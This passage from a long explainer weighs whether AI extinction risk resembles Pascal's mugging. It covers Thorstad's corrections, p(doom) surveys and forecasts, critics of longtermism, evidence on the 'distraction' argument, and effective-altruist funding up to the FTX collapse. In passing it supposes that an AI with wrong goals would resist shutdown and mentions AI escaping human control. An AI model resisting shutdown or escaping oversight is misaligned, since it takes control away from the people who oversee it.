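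David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that Bostrom and others miscalculate the expected value of reducing existential risk. He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully and that only outcomes matter.

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives depend on humanity surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r) to the power of ten million. For that chance to reach even 1 in 100 million, r has to fall to about two in a million. Yet many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%. On these assumptions, Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction in risk over the whole future would require the risk in every century to fall by a factor of about 100,000. People alive today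 might make their own century safer, but they have little control over later ones.

Bostrom's example shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century forever. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … more centuries, which adds up to four instead of ten million. At Bostrom's billion lives per century, that makes 4 billion expected future lives, fewer than the 8 billion people now alive. Lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 40 future lives in expectation instead of 100 million.

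Thorstad shows the effect on an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who asked whether it would be worth spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of an extinction-level biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that humanity would survive for a million years if it avoided the catastrophe. Thorstad added the chance that something else would destroy humanity first, and then counted only the reduction in risk during the present century. The table gives the cost of each year of life saved.

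| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original estimate | With total risk of 20% per century | Also counting only this century's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

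The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. After both corrections, none of the estimates in the table is that cheap. But if the total risk is only 1% per century, the cost in the top row falls to between $13 and $50. This is awkward for people who stress how dangerous the future is, because removing one danger helps less when there are many others.

Thorstad's last correction concerns population. Birth rates fall as countries grow richer, and standard demographic models give a significant chance that the world's population will drop well below a billion. Space settlement may also be slower than longtermists suppose. A *Summary* of his argument describes a model in which settlers move on from each new planet at once. If they instead take 1,000 years to fill each planet before leaving for the next, reducing existential risk is the better choice only when the risk of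 extinction stays below about 0.145% per century. That limit is almost ten times stricter than the one for settlers who move on at once.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that these corrections are far too small to matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach a state of almost no risk, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, and a 10% chance that it would get there without dying of something else first. Reducing risk today then becomes 100 times less valuable, but a hundredth of 10⁵² lives is still 10⁵⁰. Both this paper and a comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, make the good point that someone unsure how dangerous later centuries will be should average over the possibilities, and that the safest futures contribute nearly all the lives to that average.

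But this defence makes the comparison with the mugger more apt. If dividing the stakes by 100 makes no difference, it is hard to see what evidence could, and the post later argues that even a tiny chance of infinitely many happy minds would settle the question. The defence also assumes more than the original argument did, as a commenter on the post points out. The original required only dangerous technology and a large future population, but the defence requires a technology that could also eliminate every other risk, which someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible will not accept.

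Thorstad's criticism therefore seriously weakens arguments from astronomical stakes. It weakens an argument that counts only people alive today much less, since their number doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts.

### How small are the chances?

Most people who work on AI safety think that the danger is large. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports what a number of them said when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them said that the chance was one in a sextillion but worth worrying about because septillions of lives were at stake. The sample is biased, since people who study the evidence and conclude that AI is harmless tend to find other jobs. The article's own guess is about 1%, which is roughly the share of Americans who are in prison and is large enough to reason about without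 exotic mathematics.

Societies also take precautions against much smaller risks. A jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 hours of flight, but airlines use aircraft that can reach an airport on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators, although most will never face one. The chance that an engine failure will cause a fatal crash on a particular flight is well below one in a million. Astronomers track asteroids that have perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation this century. Hardly anyone regards these precautions as examples of Pascal's mugging.

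A high risk does not fully answer the charge, though. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that a choice is Pascalian when it has only a tiny probability of changing the outcome, however likely the outcome itself may be. (P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) In the paper's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone either to heaven or to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should keep your wallet because the chance that handing it over will make any difference is minute.

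Thornley still thinks that people should work on AI safety, because a few companies and governments control the development of AI, their policies are unsettled, and most people are only a few introductions away from someone with influence over them. The last reason is weaker than it sounds, since most people are also a few introductions away from a president and very few of them change what the president does.

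If the risk of everyone dying is 5%, and 10,000 people working on the problem could together bring it down to 4.5%, each of them reduces the risk by one in two million on average. That is an expected 4,000 lives saved, counting only the 8 billion people now living. For comparison, Carey quotes an estimate that a volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result, and people rarely call campaigning a case of Pascal's mugging. A comment on the LessWrong copy of Thornley's post makes the related argument that when many small actions add up to a significant change, it makes sense to judge them together.

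The half a percentage point in this calculation is an assumption, and it might even have the wrong sign. People who work on AI safety disagree about which projects reduce the danger, and many think that some respected ones increase it. Matthews wrote in 2015 that the research itself might make an AI catastrophe more likely, a risk with no equivalent in the mugging, where the victim can lose only a wallet.

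### Where p(doom) comes from

People who accept that a 5% risk would be serious may still deny that anybody knows the risk is 5%. Many published figures began as judgments by small groups of interested people. Thorstad lists the best known of the older estimates, which cover all kinds of dangers. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6. Attendees at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing this century.

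The term p(doom) started as half-joking shorthand on internet forums such as LessWrong and spread to newspapers in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Kevin Roose's *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric* (2023), in The New York Times, reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put his at between 10 and 25%, while Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15%. Such figures are hard to compare because one person may mean extinction and another a permanent loss of human control, and they often give no date. Some also assume that companies will continue as they are, while others allow for the possibility that they will change.

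*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey took place in late 2023, and about 15% of those contacted responded. It included three versions of the question about catastrophe, which went to different respondents.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
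| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row describes one way the catastrophe in the first row could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of progress. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116, although the two achievements are very similar. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that the danger is 5%.

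Experienced forecasters have given lower figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts on catastrophic risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. After months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Both groups' estimates had hardly changed, although they had read each other's reasons.

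### Should an untested number count?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on any of these figures. They reasoned that insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from records of earlier accidents, but there are no earlier cases of a species building machines more capable than itself. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory for predicting what advanced AI will do. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as feelings made to look precise. They think a democratic government owes citizens a better justification when it restricts what they may do.

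In their view, a forecaster's good record on other questions does not solve the problem. Forecasters build their reputations on fairly common events, such as elections and recessions. Testing whether 0.4% or 4% is the better estimate for a rare event would require observing hundreds of similar cases, and human extinction can happen at most once.

By 2025, some of the forecasting tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more badly. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. This weakens the case for preferring the lower estimate of extinction risk simply because it came from better forecasters. But it doesn't show that the higher estimate is right, because participants who were more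 worried about extinction were not noticeably more accurate on those questions.

Decision theorists reply instead that refusing to state a probability does not avoid the decision. A government that leaves AI unregulated acts as though the expected harm were smaller than the cost of regulation. If it won't say how likely it thinks the harm is, nobody can examine that judgment. Many decision theorists would agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a single figure is too precise, and would use a range. If a policy makes sense at both 0.4% and 10%, people can support it without agreeing on the probability.

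There is also a mathematical reason to discount weakly supported numbers without ignoring them. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set it out in 2011 in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. Suppose charities typically do about 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a new charity does 1,000 units, but the estimate is so rough that its own standard deviation is 1,000. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate weights each figure by one over the square of its standard deviation:

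(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.000001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001

By this reasoning, a claim of 10³⁵ lives saved should barely influence a donor, because an estimate that large could be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude. But this conclusion assumes that charities' effectiveness follows a bell curve. If a few charities really are thousands of times better than the rest, a rough but enormous estimate deserves more attention.

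Karnofsky's adjustment separates cases that people tend to lump together as "Pascalian". The chance of an asteroid strike is tiny, but astronomers can calculate it from craters and orbits, and it makes sense to act on it. Pascal can only guess the probability that the mugger comes from the Seventh Dimension, and his guess could be wrong by any amount. Estimates of AI risk are much higher than Pascal's, but they are more like his guess than an astronomer's calculation.

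### What is left to argue about

Matthews, Carey, Alexander and Yudkowsky would all refuse to pay Pascal's mugger. They disagree about whether AI risk resembles the mugger's offer, partly because they disagree about how large the danger is. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies an expected toll of about 30 million deaths among people now alive, and it is nearly 4,000 times higher than one in a million. A critic who calls the risk itself Pascalian has to believe that all of these groups are wrong by several orders of magnitude. They could be, but showing that requires an argument about how AI systems work, which the story of the mugger doesn't provide.

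The critic's best reply is that a probability nobody can test should carry little weight, even when many people give similar ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found support for this among the American public. When it asked for the probability of human extinction as a percentage, the typical answer was a few per cent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike, the typical answer fell to one in many millions. Changing the format was enough to turn an ordinary probability into a Pascalian one. Researchers and trained forecasters probably give steadier answers, but no one has a record of predicting extinctions that would prove it.

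The remaining dispute is about small contributions to reducing a large risk, and the answer depends on who is deciding. A donor with $1,000 can reasonably doubt that the money will change anything, even if the chance of disaster is 10%. A government that can require every AI company in its territory to test its systems can't reasonably have the same doubt, because its decision could affect a large part of the risk.

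## What did critics of longtermism object to, and were they right about distraction?

In 2015 Dylan Matthews worried that enthusiasm for AI research would crowd out work on global poverty. Over the next decade, critics on the political left and in AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased software and surveillance, expanded that worry into a wider case against longtermism. Some object to adding up future lives at all, and others to how few people do it. Their best-known charge is the distraction argument, the claim that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms AI does now. It is also the easiest to test, because it predicts how the public, funders and legislators will behave.

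### What the sums leave out

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. MacAskill measured good in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health. On the scale he used, a year of blindness is worth 0.4 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old who lives to 70 therefore gains 0.6 × 50, or 30 QALYs, while drugs for a 40-year-old with AIDS gain about 6.5. Srinivasan pointed out that the weights come from asking people how good a life is, and that different groups give different answers. Dialysis patients rate their own lives at 0.56, but people who don't need dialysis predict that life on it would rate 0.39, so someone has to decide whose ratings to use before calculating QALYs.

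Politics is even harder to measure. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into electoral politics. He put her chance of becoming an MP at 1 in 30, estimated the resources an MP controls, and valued the attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asked what the same method would give for becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, since nobody can put a value or a probability on a society unrecognisably different from this one. She thought the method favoured whatever existing institutions make easy to count. She also thought people could use uncertain figures to reach the conclusion they wanted. Her main example was AI, where technology investors had embraced a calculation that made computer research the most important cause in the world.

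Effective altruists took the review well. A post on their forum, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, called it some of the most thoughtful criticism they had received from outside. Their usual answer is that the method is politically neutral, so anyone who thinks a protest movement does more good than bednets can try to show that. Srinivasan accepted this in principle. Halfway through the book, she set up a regular donation to one of the charities MacAskill recommends, so her distrust of the calculations did not extend to cases where the evidence was good.

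The philosopher Alice Crary made a more radical objection in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in Radical Philosophy in 2023. She argues that nobody can understand an injustice without knowing its history, and that a total of human wellbeing calculated from no particular point of view leaves that history out. Longtermists ask whether adding happy people to the world makes it better. Crary thinks that question has no coherent answer when put so abstractly, and that philosophers should stop trying to answer it. If she is right, an expected value calculated from 10¹⁶ future lives is meaningless.

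Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer, two philosophers sympathetic to effective altruism, have argued that effective altruists can assess social movements and use the qualitative evidence that sociologists use. Crary replies that the detached standpoint would still distort the assessment. But a health ministry with a fixed budget has to compare treatments for blindness and AIDS, and Crary does not explain how it should. Srinivasan's narrower complaint is harder to answer, because a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell which judgements went into it.

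### Future people and living people

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had once written a book in defence of longtermism, published two essays against it in 2021. The second, *against longtermism*, called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today." The first, Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), set out the objection with an example. Suppose you can lift a billion living people out of extreme poverty, or else benefit 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who might exist if humanity settles the local supercluster of galaxies. That percentage is 10⁻¹³ as a fraction, so:

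10²³ people × 10⁻¹³ = 10¹⁰ people

Torres argues that a longtermist who decides by the number of people helped should leave one billion people in poverty if doing so would benefit ten billion people in the future. Torres finds this conclusion appalling and expects most readers to agree.

Torres and Srinivasan both quoted Nick Bostrom's claim that a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. Neither mentioned the error in his arithmetic, but the error did not affect their case, because they objected to basing any decision on such a number.

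Torres's practical concern was climate change. Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000, against 1 in 10 for AI. Crary notes with some anger that Ord also says 13 degrees of warming would be a calamity "of an unprecedented scale" but probably not an existential one. Torres feared that rich and powerful people would take this as permission to stop worrying about a disaster that will mostly hurt the poor.

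The writer Ozy Brennan defends longtermists against Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan observes that climate policy also puts future people ahead of living ones, some of whom have to choose between dinner and the petrol they need to get to work. Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to cause human extinction within 30 years.

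That is too strong. Suppose climate change were certain to kill 100 million people but could not cause extinction. Those deaths would matter as much as 1.25 percentage points of extinction risk if only the 8 billion people now alive count, but only as much as a millionth of a percentage point if 10¹⁶ future lives count too. Counting future lives therefore changes the comparison by a factor of more than a million. But Brennan is right about the case people argue over. At Ord's odds, AI has an expected toll of 800 million living people, so it would outrank this imaginary climate disaster whether or not future lives count.

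Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, suggested in 2021 that people might not need to choose between helping people now and improving the long-term future. He doubted that the present is a uniquely decisive moment, but argued that if it is, helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to improve the future as anything else. If it isn't, that help will still have done good.

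Torres also made longtermists sound more extreme than they are. The Current Affairs essay quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four", but omits the start of his sentence, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom does not call himself a utilitarian. The essay also quotes his remark that a collapse of civilisation would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but omits the next sentence, where he suggests that we should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

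### Could vast stakes justify harm now?

Torres also feared that someone who believes in 10⁵⁸ future lives could excuse almost any crime committed to protect them. Crary shares this fear. She accepts that many longtermists oppose violence but thinks their theory contains few safeguards against it.

Both critics point to a passage in the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, a longtermist philosopher. He wrote that it now seemed to him substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate more and so do more for future generations. Torres connected the passage with white supremacy. Crary reports that Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries have more intrinsic value and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. He didn't withdraw the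 reasoning that had alarmed his critics.

Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases, such as whether to tell the truth to a Nazi at the door, and that hardly anyone lives by the answers. Longtermists treat Pascal's mugging as a paradox to escape. They call refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion "getting off the crazy train". If you reason your way to endorsing genocide, it is far more likely that you made a mistake than that genocide is a duty. Brennan adds that Torres found little evidence of longtermists acting on such reasoning.

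Brennan concedes, though, that nobody has a principled account of when to stop following expected-value reasoning. The two sides are therefore closer than their tone suggests. Crary says the arithmetic cannot rule out atrocities, and Brennan relies on human caution, not the arithmetic, to rule them out. This dispute matters for the public reception of longtermism because the psychological experiments on trust found that people who reject a sacrifice tend to distrust anyone who would make it.

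Torres's most concrete example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's support for a hypothetical treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing advanced AI, even nuclear powers. Brennan answers that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, which would need to be enforced. Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people, since he expects AI to kill everyone now alive.

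### Who does the counting?

In December 2021 two existential risk researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge, made a related criticism. Their paper, *Democratising Risk*, argued that a single "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field. Its followers counted a failure to reach a technologically advanced future as an existential catastrophe, and so built a contested vision of the good life into their definition of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from that vision. They also wanted the public to have a say in which risks humanity takes, rather than leaving the decision to a small and unrepresentative group.

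Few people outside the field noticed the main philosophical objections, which were up to seven years old by November 2022. When MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* that August, the press was mostly admiring. Elon Musk told his more than 100 million Twitter followers that the book was "a close match for my philosophy". The New Yorker ran a long profile of MacAskill on 8 August, Time put the movement on its cover, and in September MacAskill appeared on The Daily Show. Radical Philosophy describes this as a coming-out party for a tradition that had mostly escaped public notice. Exceptions to the praise included *The New Moral Mathematics*, a critical review by the philosopher Kieran Setiya in the Boston Review. In September, Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) mocked the movement for having once used "Super Hardcore Do-Gooders" as a placeholder name, and reported that donors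 had apparently committed $46 billion to its causes. The general mood changed only in November, when FTX, one of the movement's largest funders, went bankrupt.

Later that month the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google, applied the argument about money to AI. She wrote in Wired that effective altruism was pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety. She said wealthy believers had paid for a race to build all-powerful machines in the name of preventing a catastrophe, while existing systems exploited workers and discriminated against minorities. Crary's version concerns philanthropy in general. Tax exemptions let rich donors direct money that voters could otherwise have controlled, and she thinks the donors like longtermism because it casts them as saviours and doesn't question the source of their wealth.

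Brennan answers that every social movement raises money, advises governments and courts influential people. The largest effective altruist funder also divides its money among causes, including ones that help people now. This is a fair defence against the suggestion of a conspiracy, but it doesn't answer Cremer and Kemp's point. Environmental charities seek influence too, and citizens may still ask who chose their priorities. However, while a vote can settle how much danger a society will accept and whose interests count, it can't determine how likely AI is to escape human control.

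Gebru and Torres joined forces in a 2024 paper that gave the whole outlook a name, TESCREAL. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which favours enhancing human beings with technology
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of mind
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon build a superhuman intelligence
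- rationalism, the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* sets out to explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do whatever a person can, became the dominant goal of AI research. Gebru and Torres trace the motive for building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice survive among people who build AGI, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible.

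Brennan thinks the label has some use. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it accelerated, though both assume that machines can have minds and that AI will largely determine the future. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their disagreement baffling. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many people worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

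The argument from ancestry is also weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Even if every early believer in AGI had been a eugenicist, resisting shutdown would still help a machine with the wrong goals achieve them. Gebru and Torres end up close to some of the people they criticise. They oppose building AGI because of the ideology behind it and the harm it does to marginalised people, while Yudkowsky opposes building it because he expects it to kill everyone.

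### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Before 2023, critics mostly said that longtermism distracted people from poverty and climate change. After ChatGPT's release and a May 2023 statement in which leading scientists and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, the charge became that talk of extinction was hiding other dangers from AI. That June, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

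Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction charge in three experiments with 10,800 people. Except for a control group, which saw no headlines, each group read five headlines with short opening texts that described AI as an existential threat, as a source of present harms such as bias and misinformation, or as a benefit. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

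The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
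| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction argument were right about individuals, the numbers in the last three rows would all be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter slightly less, though the result narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi then ran the larger June experiment, partly to check this result, and the effect did not reappear. In February, contrary to the argument, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of present harms too. In June, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

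Some readers drew stronger conclusions from this than it can support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, said the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. And the participants rated each harm separately, so they could call all of them serious without choosing between them, while a foundation dividing up a budget or a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose.

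Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislative attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

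### Budgets and legislators' time

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) used press articles to reconstruct the institutional version of the distraction argument as a formal argument. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't yet exist, and these effects distract from present harms. The argument is logically valid, but Swoboda and colleagues think its premises lack support.

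Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that rise better than alarm about AI does, and it also explains the alarm. Executives dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy too, and there they played risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit concentrated on existential risk, which they think is natural for an international meeting. They also accept that there are some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so people with different fears will want to fund different research.

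A 2023 analysis of web searches and grants found that interest in AI ethics organisations held steady or grew after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news, with copyright a possible exception. Funding also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

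This evidence makes a large distraction effect in those years unlikely. A smaller one is still possible, because nobody knows how fast the grants would have grown if newspapers had never mentioned extinction. Newsom's veto is weaker evidence than it looks, since even a failed bill takes up hearings and the time of lobbyists and staff. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check the examples, which are matters of public record. Critics have not produced a case in which a legislature dropped a measure against a present harm because it was busy with extinction. Distraction is a reasonable worry, but so far there is little evidence that it has happened.

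### From the calculation to the money

Effective altruism returned to the news in September 2026, when the Trump administration began attacking it for obstructing the AI industry. Left-wing magazines then explained why they disliked it too, and their reasons had changed since 2021. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) ridicules the president for calling AI risk a hoax, but says that the movement's excesses go far beyond gloom about AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) writes in The New Republic that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

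The change is clearest in Torres's writing. The 2021 essay was full of numbers like 10²³ and 10⁵⁸. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) instead begins with Sam Bankman-Fried's penthouse, a restaurant charging $438 a head where MacAskill celebrated his book, and an $18.5 million country house near Oxford that a leading effective altruist organisation bought for conferences. Torres fears that the sale of shares in Anthropic, an AI company with close ties to the movement, will bring the movement billions more. These charges of hypocrisy and undue power would be just as serious if longtermists' calculations were flawless.

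In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis faults earlier critics for taking the movement's philosophy at face value. He finds it hard to deny that bednets are a better use of money than many other charities, but objects that the movement now spends most of its money elsewhere. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), granted roughly $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Davis argues that much of the AI money supports conferences, fellowships and think tanks for a small community of like-minded people.

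These figures, 58% compared with 18%, are the best evidence so far for the original distraction argument, which Matthews made about global poverty. But they don't show what the donors would have funded if they had never heard of AI risk. They also don't support Nature's version, because none of that money was taken from groups working on biased software.

Davis also argues that AI safety fails effective altruists' own test, which is to look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. He calls it intractable because nobody has a reliable technical plan for it, and far from neglected because Anthropic's share offering valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. On neglect, Davis confuses the value of a company that sells AI with spending on making AI safe. His point about tractability is stronger, but it counts against funding technical research, and a funder could respond by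 paying for regulation or for work on a pause.

Critics still object to expected-value calculations. In *EA Safety*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao (2026) says that effective altruists are good at expressing uncertainty within a model, such as by lowering their confidence from 80% to 60%, but bad at doubting the model itself. A probability can't express the possibility that people in another culture or discipline have noticed something the model can't represent. Srinivasan made much the same point about the anti-capitalist revolutionary in 2015, when she was writing about a movement that advised students on their careers. Rao says he is speaking up now because the movement has become too powerful to ignore.

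## What did the FTX collapse have to do with expected-value reasoning?

Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance to earn money he could give away. After studying physics at MIT, he worked for the trading firm Jane Street, then left to found a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research. In 2019 he opened FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrencies. By early 2022, still in his twenties, he was one of the 100 richest Americans. He had told interviewers that expected-value reasoning had guided his career. He was arrested for fraud later that year.

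FTX failed because Alameda had spent FTX customers' deposits. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that it took billions of dollars of this money at Bankman-Fried's direction, through systems he had set up for the purpose. Molly White's *The FTX trial, day five* describes how Alameda also borrowed from lenders who could demand repayment at any time, and put the money into young companies whose shares it could not quickly sell. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in mid-2022 and lenders wanted their money back, Alameda repaid them with customers' deposits.

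In early November a rival exchange, Binance, announced it would sell its holding of FTT, a token that FTX had issued and Alameda counted among its main assets. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. The run exposed an $8 billion shortfall in their accounts, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

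### Money for effective altruism and AI safety

When Bankman-Fried was still a student, William MacAskill had encouraged him to earn money in order to give it away. Ten years later, 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Bankman-Fried said he had given away between $50 million and $100 million, and hoped to give billions a year within five to ten years. His largest cause at the time was lobbying for pandemic preparedness.

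In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund, which made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis had alarmed Émile Torres and Alice Crary, ran it, and MacAskill advised it. By the end of June it had made about 260 grants and investments worth $132 million. AI safety was one of its main interests. That September the fund published an estimate that if anyone built advanced AI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that people would lose control of it, with catastrophic and permanent results. It offered $1.5 million to anyone whose arguments moved that estimate below 3% or above 75%.

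Sam Bankman-Fried made his biggest bet on AI in late 2021, when he invested $500 million in Anthropic, then a little-known start-up, for a 13.5% stake. Grigera Naón reports that Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei moved in the same circles and were both concerned about the risks of powerful AI.

### Double or nothing

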